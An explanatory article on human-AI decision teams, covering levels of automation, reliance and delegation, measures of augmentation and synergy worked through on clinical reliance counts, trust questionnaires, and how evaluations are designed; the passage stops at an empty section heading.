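# Human-AI teams in high-stakes decisions: when people delegate to AI advisers, and how team performance is measured

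## What is a human-AI team, and when has a decision been delegated?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that contribute to the same decision or task, and the team is judged by the result they reach together. For example, a radiologist might look for a fracture on a wrist X-ray while a program shows its estimate beside the image, such as an 85% probability of a fracture. The program is a decision-support system because it supplies a prediction and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, a summary of a 2026 framework for such teams, lists health care, emergency response, finance, transportation and governance as fields where AI now takes part in decisions. Judges, social workers and military officers also work with advisory systems.

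### Stages and levels of automation

A hospital can set up the same program in several ways. The program can inform, showing only the 85%. It can recommend, proposing a diagnosis of "fracture". It can decide subject to a veto, filing the report unless the radiologist stops it within a few minutes. Or it can decide alone, and no radiologist opens the image. The program may be equally accurate in all four arrangements, but the radiologist has less influence on the result in each one than in the one before.

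Engineers working on aircraft, industrial plants and remote-controlled vehicles developed a vocabulary for these differences. *Automation* (2003), in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, defines automation as a device or system accomplishing by itself a function that a person used to carry out. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the levels and added four stages at which a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level. In the wrist example, the X-ray machine acquires the image and the program does much of the analysis, while people alone still choose the treatment and apply the plaster cast.

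Applied to the choice of a diagnosis, the ten levels look like this:

| Level | What the computer does | With the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads the image alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The program lists every finding to consider |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three likeliest findings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes "fracture" |
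| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It files a drafted report once she signs |
| 6 | Leaves limited time for a veto, then acts | It files the report after ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It files the report and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It notifies her of the cases it selects |
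| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | No radiologist has any part in the reading |

Up to level 5, nothing reaches the patient's file until the radiologist acts, whereas from level 6 on, the program's diagnosis stands unless she acts.

The scale has critics, including, in part, Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to automation makes designers trade one for the other when they need not. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and also gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. He would therefore measure control and automation on separate axes. His objection is fair as a point about design, but the ten levels are still adequate for the narrower question of whose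 diagnosis goes into the file.

### Reliance, trust and delegation

At levels 2 to 4 the program is an adviser, and reliance means following its advice on a case. Suppose the radiologist first sees no fracture, then notices the program's 85% and changes her diagnosis. She was right to follow the advice if the wrist is broken, but if it isn't, she over-relied, meaning she followed wrong advice. If she had kept her first diagnosis and the wrist was broken, she would have under-relied, meaning she rejected correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

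These labels depend on the outcome of each case, so they are stricter than they sound. If a radiologist always follows a program that is right on 95 wrists in 100, she is counted as over-relying on the other five, even if always following it was the best policy available.

Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match what people do. A clinician may distrust an AI program but follow it because forty patients are waiting, or trust it but overrule it because she knows the patient's wrist from an earlier injury. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, therefore separates the metrics for trust, reliance and appropriate reliance. A questionnaire about clinicians' trust in a system does not show how often they follow it, or how often they follow it when they should.

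Delegation goes further than reliance because the person lets the AI's decision stand without making her own, for one case or a whole class of cases. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both in a question-answering game with 23 expert players, 16 AI agents and 24 matches. A player could let an agent act without knowing what it would answer, which the researchers count as a delegation choice, or look at its suggestion and decide what to do with it, which they call adoption. They recorded 387 delegation choices and 1,440 adoption choices. When weighing suggestions, players missed 3.9% of the opportunities to use a correct one and followed a misleading one 1.7% of the time. These rates are low, but the players were experts at a game they knew well, so the rates are not a guide to how people would use AI advice in an emergency department at night.

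The official level of automation does not determine whether someone has delegated a decision. A radiologist at level 5 who signs every draft without looking at the image has delegated the diagnosis, even though the hospital's records show that she made it. A colleague at level 6 who reads every image before the ten minutes run out has not delegated it. Many cases fall between these two. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep the final approval.

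### What makes a decision high-stakes

Decisions that people call high-stakes usually share three features: a mistake can cause serious or irreversible harm, time is short, and the decision-maker often doesn't learn quickly whether she was right. Shneiderman ranks applications by the first two. Film recommendations are at the bottom. Medical, legal and financial systems are in the middle, because an alert decision-maker may have time to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague. Pacemakers, aviation and military systems are at the top, because they require rapid action and may have irreversible consequences. Ranking by field is imprecise, since urgency varies even within the middle group. A doctor has minutes to act on a suspected stroke, while a court can take weeks over a custody case whose outcome is no less serious.

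Feedback helps people learn when they should follow an adviser. A radiologist who misses a fracture may hear of it weeks later, or never, if the patient goes to another hospital. A judge who detains a defendant before trial cannot find out whether the defendant would have returned to court.

Whether a wrist is fractured has a right answer, which a later scan can supply, but other decisions have no right answer. Suppose a bus crash leaves two passengers injured and only one operating theatre is available. One experienced surgeon will first treat the patient closest to death, while another will choose the patient with most to gain from surgery. Nobody will see how the other order would have turned out, and seeing it might not end the disagreement, because the surgeons differ over what counts as the better result. A researcher can count correct fracture diagnoses, but needs another measure for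 the surgeons' decision, such as how an AI's choices compare with the spread of expert opinion. Many real decisions involve both kinds of question. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, which can be checked at least for those released, and also decide how much risk justifies detention, which events can't test.

Experiments on human-AI teams mostly use problems with a definite answer. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments and found that people worked on such problems in 52 of them. Twenty-nine included problems without a definite answer, usually alongside problems that had one.

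### From clinical prediction to language models

Researchers compared human and mechanical judgement long before today's computers made the question pressing. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of predicting such things as a student's grades or a parolee's return to crime. A clinician can weigh the facts of a case in her head, or a formula can combine them. In each of the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the clinician, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, where he put the count at 136 studies, with the clinician ahead in no more than 5% of them.

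Meehl also gave the standard argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula, because the broken leg is decisive but so rare that no one built it into the equation. Facts available to a person but not to the model are now usually called "broken-leg cases". However, Meehl and two colleagues pointed out in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many such exceptions, and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

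By the 1980s, machines in factories and cockpits were already making many of the decisions, and attention turned to what remained for the operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong in the plant. The operator also needs a sense of the current state of the process, which operators of manual plants used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

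Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they copy down the readings without taking them in. Bainbridge also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

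A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since an operator whose judgement was not good enough to make the decision has no clear standard for rejecting the computer's. The task is fully impossible only when the operator knows nothing that the computer does not. A radiologist working with a more accurate program still sees the image, and perhaps the patient, and she may misread different wrists than the program does. But experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself, give reason to doubt that she can tell when she is right and the program is wrong.

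The automation that Bainbridge described followed rules written by engineers. Machine-learning systems extract their own patterns from examples, so they can do work such as reading X-rays, which had been hard to capture in written rules. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance the images on which they will fail. Language models give advice in ordinary prose on almost any subject, and as agents they carry out whole tasks with little human involvement. This can make it unclear who has authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that when several AI agents share a piece of scientific work, titles such as "planner" or "critic" describe what each agent is expected to do but may leave open who has the right to decide.

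### The teams that researchers study

All of this is now called human-AI teaming, a term that covers very different things. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for experiments published before April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They sorted the 54 studies they found by four properties from the psychology of human teams: how the members depend on one another's actions, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how they communicate. Of these studies, 42 fell into five types.

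| Type | Studies | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI advises one person, who makes the final decision | Classifying photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles share the lead | An AI navigator with a human pilot and photographer |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads, and neither member can finish alone | A cooking game that splits the steps between the two |
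| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job as equals | Two cars on one side in a football video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job as equals | A group that agrees on quiz answers with an AI |

The radiologist belongs in the first row, which describes the arrangement with the weakest claim to being a team. The person there could do the whole task alone and keeps control throughout, so Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI is more than a tool. If a team required an AI with unique capabilities that people perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies would not qualify. Shneiderman rejects the word altogether because, in his view, computers are not teammates. Research on decision-making mostly avoids this dispute by using the term narrowly. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses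 "human-AI team" to mean a person whom an AI system assists on a prediction task. The hope is that the two together will outperform either alone, which can be tested whether or not the AI is called a teammate.

The type of team matters more when someone applies a finding from one setting to another. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about shared leadership among equals in a video game is unlikely to hold where one person makes the final decision. Games were the most common setting in their sample, with ten papers, and medicine was not among the common settings. The AI-assistant type is the closest match to a hospital or a court, but 11 of its 18 studies had people classify objects, which in one case were churches, golf balls and breeds of dog.

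## How is a team's performance measured?

Measuring a human-AI team takes three scores on the same set of cases: one for the person deciding alone, one for the AI deciding alone, and one for the two together. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that come out right. Two inequalities then define what a team has achieved:

- Augmentation: accuracy of the team > accuracy of the person
- Synergy: accuracy of the team > accuracy of the person or of the AI, whichever is higher

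Some studies measure losses instead, such as the average size of an error. Synergy then means that the team's loss is lower than both the person's and the AI's. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of wrist X-rays correctly, her AI program reads 90% correctly, and together they read 86% correctly. The program has augmented her, but there is no synergy, and the hospital would get more correct diagnoses by using the program alone.

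### Eight outcomes for a single case

An accuracy of 86% doesn't explain why the team was less accurate than the program. The radiologist may have ignored good advice or accepted bad advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) therefore records three things about each case: the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, called "reliance patterns". The method works only if the person commits to a judgement before seeing the advice.

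One of their datasets comes from 12 radiologists in Italy who classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | The shared error stood |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | The radiologist found the right answer anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | The radiologist rejected right advice |
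| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | The radiologist adopted right advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | The radiologist gave up a right judgement |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | The radiologist kept a right judgement |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | The radiologist abandoned a shared right answer |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | The shared right answer stood |

The counts add up to 1,548 decisions, although 12 readers each judging 120 scans would give 1,440. The ratios below for this and the other clinical datasets are calculated from the paper's counts, with each dataset's own total as the denominator.

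Adding up the rows gives the three accuracies. The radiologists' first judgement was right in 21 + 202 + 11 + 947 = 1,181 decisions (76.3%). The AI was right in 238 + 46 + 11 + 947 = 1,242 (80.2%). The final decision was right in 1 + 46 + 202 + 947 = 1,196 (77.3%). So the AI augmented the radiologists, raising their accuracy by one percentage point, but the team was still about three points less accurate than the AI alone.

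Nearly all of the explanation lies in the 507 decisions where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. When they agreed, the radiologist changed the answer in only 12 of 1,041 decisions.

### Adopting right advice and keeping right judgements

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. They excluded cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether a radiologist who had already diagnosed a torn ligament relied on a program that proposed the same diagnosis.

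- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person adopts the right advice. For the knee scans this is 46 / (46 + 238) = 46/284, or 16%.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right judgement. For the knee scans this is 202 / (202 + 21) = 202/223, or 91%.

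The radiologists kept their own judgement in 440 of the 507 cases where they disagreed with the AI. They kept 91% of their right judgements and 84% of their wrong ones, a gap of only seven percentage points, so the 91% is weak evidence that they could catch the AI's mistakes. The two ratios have to be read together, because somebody who never looked at the advice would score 100% on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance.

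The potential gain was large. Someone who always sided with the radiologist or the AI when either was right would have reached 94.6% accuracy, failing only on the 83 decisions where both were wrong at first. Just to be more accurate than the AI, the radiologists would have had to adopt correct advice 93 times instead of 46, with everything else unchanged.

Endoscopists did much better in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one of them watched 504 short videos of lesions in the colon and said whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They watched every video in two sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first session the AI only drew a box around the lesion, and in the second it also offered a diagnosis. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination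 of the tissue.

In Campagner and colleagues' counts for this experiment, which total 10,580 decisions, the endoscopists alone were right 76.9% of the time, the AI 72.9% and the team 80.2%, so the team achieved synergy. The endoscopists adopted the AI's advice in 827 of the 1,078 cases (77%) where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own judgement in 954 of the 1,494 (64%) where they were right and it was wrong. They gave up right judgements far more readily than the radiologists did, but still gained from the advice because they kept only 23% of their wrong ones. The gap between the 64% and the 23% is 41 points, against seven for the radiologists.

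The comparison is imperfect. Endoscopists made their "first judgement" at least two weeks before their final one, so some changes of mind had nothing to do with the advice. When an endoscopist's first answer matched the AI's, the final answer differed in about 5% of cases, compared with 1% for the knee scans. The AI also sometimes gave no clear diagnosis. The counts probably include those cases as AI errors, since the total is so close to 21 times 504, and that would make the AI easier to beat.

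Reverberi and colleagues instead measured how the AI's advice changed the odds of a correct diagnosis, adjusting for the difficulty of each lesion and the skill of each endoscopist. Correct advice multiplied the odds by 3.48 and wrong advice divided them by 1.85, so correct advice had the larger effect.

Researchers sometimes merge the two ratios into a single rate of appropriate reliance, which can rise even when people get no better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised such a rate by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more, such as a more persuasive tone, will raise the merged rate.

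### What has to happen for a team to win

The eight counts also show exactly what synergy requires. Take the team against the AI first. The team gains a case whenever the person overrules wrong advice and loses one whenever the person overrules right advice. Against the person alone, it gains a case whenever the person adopts right advice and loses one whenever the person gives in to wrong advice. If people never depart from an answer they share with the AI, synergy therefore comes down to two conditions, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction:

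- Human Correction: right judgements kept > right advice rejected
- Algorithmic Correction: right advice adopted > right judgements given up

The team must settle most disagreements correctly, both when the human is right and when the AI is right. The radiologists met the Algorithmic Correction condition (46 against 21) but failed the Human Correction condition (202 against 238). The endoscopists met both (954 against 251, and 827 against 540).

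When people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, the team outperforms both parties only if each margin exceeds a penalty, which is the number of shared right answers they change to wrong ones minus the number of shared errors they correct. In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists changed 16 shared right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 shared errors, a penalty of 6, while their margins were 36 and 33. The team gained nine points over the better party, but the study used only 12 images, so that figure could easily change.

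Since these conditions are the definition of synergy rearranged, they cannot predict which teams will succeed. What they do is locate the failure. The paper applies them to seven clinical datasets, three of which show synergy:

| Dataset | Person | AI | Team | Right advice adopted | Right judgement kept | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 16% | 91% | No |
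| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 41% | 86% | No |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 37% | 85% | No |
| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 34% | 85% | No |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 34% | 78% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 77% | 64% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 81% | 90% | Yes |

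The AI augmented the doctors in all seven datasets, but synergy appeared only in the three where the doctors were already more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the doctors kept 85% to 91% of their right judgements and adopted at most 41% of the right advice, so if anything they corrected the AI too much. These figures don't support Campagner and colleagues' explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI leads people to stop correcting it. A simpler explanation is that a better AI is harder to outperform, and doctors can't outperform it if they follow its advice only occasionally.

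The two middle rows of endoscopy results show this too. Doctors judging bowel inflammation adopted right advice as often as doctors judging ulcerative colitis, and kept more of their own right judgements. Yet the colitis team achieved synergy and the inflammation team just missed it, because the colitis doctors, unlike the inflammation doctors, performed better than their AI to begin with.

Appropriate reliance, as Campagner and colleagues define it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for synergy. They count reliance as appropriate when people adopt right advice more often than they reject it, and keep their own right judgements more often than they give them up. The colitis doctors rejected about two-thirds of the right advice and still had synergy, so appropriate reliance isn't necessary. A hypothetical example shows that it isn't sufficient. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements,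 and a doctor adopts its advice in 60 of those 90 and keeps her own right judgement in 8 of the other 10, she meets both conditions but gets 68 cases right, while the AI alone would have got 90. None of the seven datasets contains such a case.

### Following the AI too rarely, or on the wrong cases

All of these ratios grade each decision by its outcome. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, first judgement and advice, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected result. This comparison separates following the AI too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong cases, which calls for a different remedy.

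The method needs four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the person or always following the AI.
- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score.
- The restricted benchmark is what the ideal would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but could choose the cases.
- The actual score is what the real people achieved.

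The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that working together could add. The drop from the benchmark to the restricted benchmark is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The drop from the restricted benchmark to the actual score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by this maximum gain so that studies on different scales can be compared.

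The knee counts can serve as a rough worked example if we treat all the radiologists as one decision-maker and assume that an ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. The baseline is then the AI's 80.2%, and the benchmark is 94.6%. The AI was right in 284 of the 507 disagreements (56%), but the radiologists followed it in only 67 (13%). An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI in 67 disagreements would choose ones where it was right and reach 80.6%. The radiologists reached 77.3%. Of their 17.4-point shortfall from the benchmark, 14.0 points came from following the AI too rarely and 3.4 from following it on the wrong cases. As shares of the 14.4 points between the baseline and the benchmark, these losses are 0.97 and 0.23, which add up to more than 1 because the team finished below the baseline.

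This example assumes perfect insight into who is right, but the scan may not contain enough information to tell. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, which requires data on each case. The conclusion about the radiologists would probably still hold under that benchmark. A decision-maker with perfect insight would follow the AI in 56% of disagreements, and one with no insight would follow it in all of them, because the AI was right more often than the radiologists.

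A reanalysis in the same paper led to the opposite diagnosis. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help, and the teams did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling such people how accurate the AI is overall would not help them much, because they need some sign of which answers to doubt.

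The method can also show that a study could not have found synergy. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgements. The method's main limitation is that it assumes a choice between two answers. It doesn't fit a doctor who is considering 60 milligrams, gets a recommendation of 40 from a program, and prescribes 50.

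### Probabilities, unequal errors and effort

A program that puts the probability of a wrist fracture at 85% gives more information than one that reports only "fracture", but counting right and wrong answers ignores the difference. The Brier score uses the stated probability. For each case, it is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. At 85%, the program scores (0.85 − 1)² ≈ 0.02 if the wrist is broken and (0.85 − 0)² ≈ 0.72 if it isn't. A radiologist who puts the probability at 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The average over many cases is a loss that can be used directly in the inequality for synergy.

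The choice of score can change how an AI ranks against human experts. According to a report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI that read chest X-rays beat 78% of 227 radiologists on AUROC and 90% on root-mean-squared error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order in which a reader ranks the patients. Root-mean-squared error, like the Brier score, also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, so a radiologist who ranks patients well but overstates every risk does worse on it.

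The choice of measure can even affect whether augmentation appears at all. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, both as a probability and as a yes or no. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, people with AI advice did better than unaided people on the probabilities but only matched them on the yes-or-no answers. The participants apparently had no fixed rule for turning a probability into a yes or no. A court deciding whether to release or detain someone would care about the yes-or-no answer.

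Accuracy also counts every error equally, although missing a fracture is usually worse than putting a healthy wrist in plaster. Suppose that, among 1,000 wrists, a program alone misses 30 fractures and raises 20 false alarms. A radiologist alone misses 40 and raises 50, and the two together miss 10 and raise 60. The program is the most accurate, at 95%, against 93% for the team and 91% for the radiologist. But if one missed fracture does as much harm as ten false alarms, the total harm is 320 units for the program, 450 for the radiologist and 160 for the team, so the same decisions now count as synergy. The figure of ten is a judgement about harm that no experiment can supply, so whether the team counts as better may depend on who makes that judgement.

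A team's performance also includes how much time and effort its decisions take. A team that gains one point of accuracy but takes twice as long over each image may leave other patients waiting. Time is easy to record, while researchers usually measure workload by asking people how mentally demanding they found the task. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, instead recorded electrical activity in the brain, which doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own effort.

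### What trust questionnaires can show

Questionnaires are the easiest way to study how people regard an AI adviser. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used two parts of a standard Trust in Automation questionnaire, one on a person's general readiness to trust such systems and one on trust in automation itself.

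People's stated reliance on an AI is a weak guide to how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

People's reliance on advice can also change while their trust stays about the same. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and half of the participants saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Highlighting raised the share of right advice that people adopted from 30% to 39%, but average trust was 4.45 without it and 4.40 with it. A researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that highlighting had no effect. Trust is still worth measuring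 for other purposes, such as finding out whether clinicians will agree to use a system.

### The lack of agreed measures

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no consensus on how to measure it. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported a rate of over-reliance, and 8 reported a rate of under-reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative AI reliance, and nine used their measure of relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer.

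Several of these measures have the same name but different meanings. Ten of the 22 studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. On this view, anyone who ends up wrong after correct advice has under-relied, whatever their initial answer. The knee radiologists under-relied on 249 of 1,242 pieces of correct advice, or 20%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the radiologist was wrong at first, which puts under-reliance at 238 of 284, or 84%. Over-reliance falls from 34% on the traditional view to 9% on theirs. Two studies could therefore report under-reliance of 20% and 84% even if their participants behaved identically.

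Researchers also use different terms for the same behavior. When a person starts out wrong and adopts right advice, the traditional term is "appropriate reliance", while Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance" and Campagner and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance for a whole set of decisions as synergy, which rules out having one without the other, but Campagner and colleagues prove that this can happen.

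Simpler measures have limitations too. *Knowing About Knowing* gives formulas for three such measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. It is 71% for the knee scans, mostly because the radiologists and the AI had agreed from the start. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, here 13%. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. Accuracy after initial disagreement, perhaps the most informative of the three, is the share of disagreements in which the person's final answer is right. The radiologists were right in 248 of their 507 disagreements with the AI, or 49%, about what they would have achieved by choosing between the two answers at random.

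If a study publishes all eight counts, readers can calculate all of these measures except the questionnaires, the probabilities and Guo and colleagues' more cautious benchmark. Reporting the counts is therefore more useful than reporting any one ratio, though it requires cases with a right answer.

### Is synergy the right target?

Synergy is the usual standard of success in this research, and teams often miss it, as a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that it should not be the standard at all, at least not on its own. The paper calls it complementarity and makes four objections:

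- There is no developed theory of how a person's and an AI's answers combine into a better one.
- Synergy is only visible afterwards, once the right answers are in, so it cannot tell a doctor whom to believe about the patient in front of her.
- It is relative. An unskilled person and a poor program have synergy if they are slightly less bad together, and a gain on average can hide worse results for one group of patients.
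- It ignores the size of the gain and what the gain cost in time, training and attention.

The last two objections are serious when synergy is measured by accuracy, but a different score partly answers them. A loss that includes the harm of each error and the minutes spent on each case would no longer reward a slow team for a trivial gain, and researchers can calculate it separately for each group of patients. The objection about timing is harder to answer, but it applies equally to the accuracy of a doctor or a blood test, and people routinely use track records to decide whom to believe.

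That is close to what the paper proposes. It treats past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as whether the team has been tested on patients like these and whether anyone monitors its errors. Synergy is not necessary under this proposal. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a patient would still have good reason to accept a diagnosis from a doctor who simply passed on its answer.

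Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, considers a much stricter target. He compares the team with whichever party is better on each case, rather than whichever is better on average as in the usual definition. For the knee scans, this means beating 94.6% instead of 80.2%. He proves that a team that chooses between the person's answer and the AI's can at best match this target. The same is true for yes-or-no questions answered with a probability, even if the team settles on a probability between the two. A team can beat the target when estimating quantities. For example, if a doctor measures a 20-millimetre lesion as 17 millimetres and the program measures it as 24, their average of 20.5 is closer than either estimate.

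Ferrario suggests that the stricter target may suit high-stakes decisions. That target seems more useful as an upper limit, because it shows how much a team could still gain by choosing better. If it were the pass mark, every team that works by accepting or rejecting advice would fail, even one that accepted all the correct advice and rejected all the incorrect advice.

Synergy is the relevant test when the AI could be used alone, and augmentation when it could not, as when the law requires a doctor or a judge to decide. Suppose a real program performed like the simulated one in the knee study. A hospital that had to leave the decision to a radiologist would gain one point of accuracy by installing it, but a hospital free to use the program alone would lose three points by letting the radiologist overrule it.

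## How is an evaluation of a human-AI team designed?

The design of an evaluation depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital that must leave every diagnosis to a radiologist needs only two arms, radiologists with the wrist program and radiologists without it. If the hospital could also let the program report on its own, it needs a third arm for the program alone. That arm usually adds little work, because researchers can run the program on every image and score its answers without using a radiologist's time. All three arms need comparable images, since a program that reads 90% of a manufacturer's test images correctly may do worse on the hospital's own patients.

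The person-alone arm is harder to define, because hardly anyone works without tools. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of "human uplift studies". These experiments, mostly randomised controlled trials (RCTs), measure how much access to a language model improves people's performance on a task. The control group had only basic internet search in some studies, and access to human experts or other software in others. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants. Any measured benefit is therefore relative to whatever the control group had. For a hospital, the useful control is what its radiologists do now, including asking a colleague about a difficult image.

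### Participants, cases and outcomes

Participants should resemble the people who will use the system, but those people are often expensive or unavailable. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who want to know whether AI would help an attacker have to recruit students or professionals as substitutes. Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Another interviewee expected a complete novice to gain very little from a language model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can measure participants' experience with AI beforehand and balance it between the arms, or give everyone the same training.

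The choice of cases can determine an evaluation's result in advance. If researchers fill a study with images that the program tends to misread, the program becomes easy to outperform, and a finding of synergy is weak evidence of synergy in routine clinical work.

Realistic settings are also harder to observe. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) compares field experiments with laboratory studies on this point. In a field experiment, people do their real work, but researchers usually see only the finished product. In a laboratory, researchers can see more of how people work, but the tasks are less like the job. Lepine and colleagues analysed people's conversations with a language model during a financial valuation task and found a pattern that scores for the finished valuations would not have revealed. Using more of the model's material generally went with better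 results, but the benefit depended on how coherent the model's replies were and how close they were to what the person already knew.

AI can also raise a score without improving the ability being measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines that draws on medicine, psychology and other fields, warns that fluent or lengthy text can inflate scores in this way. If doctors write up their diagnoses, graders should score only the diagnosis, without knowing which doctors had access to AI. The doctors nearly always know whether they had access, so their expectations of the AI may account for part of the measured effect.

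### Three ways to compare people with and without advice

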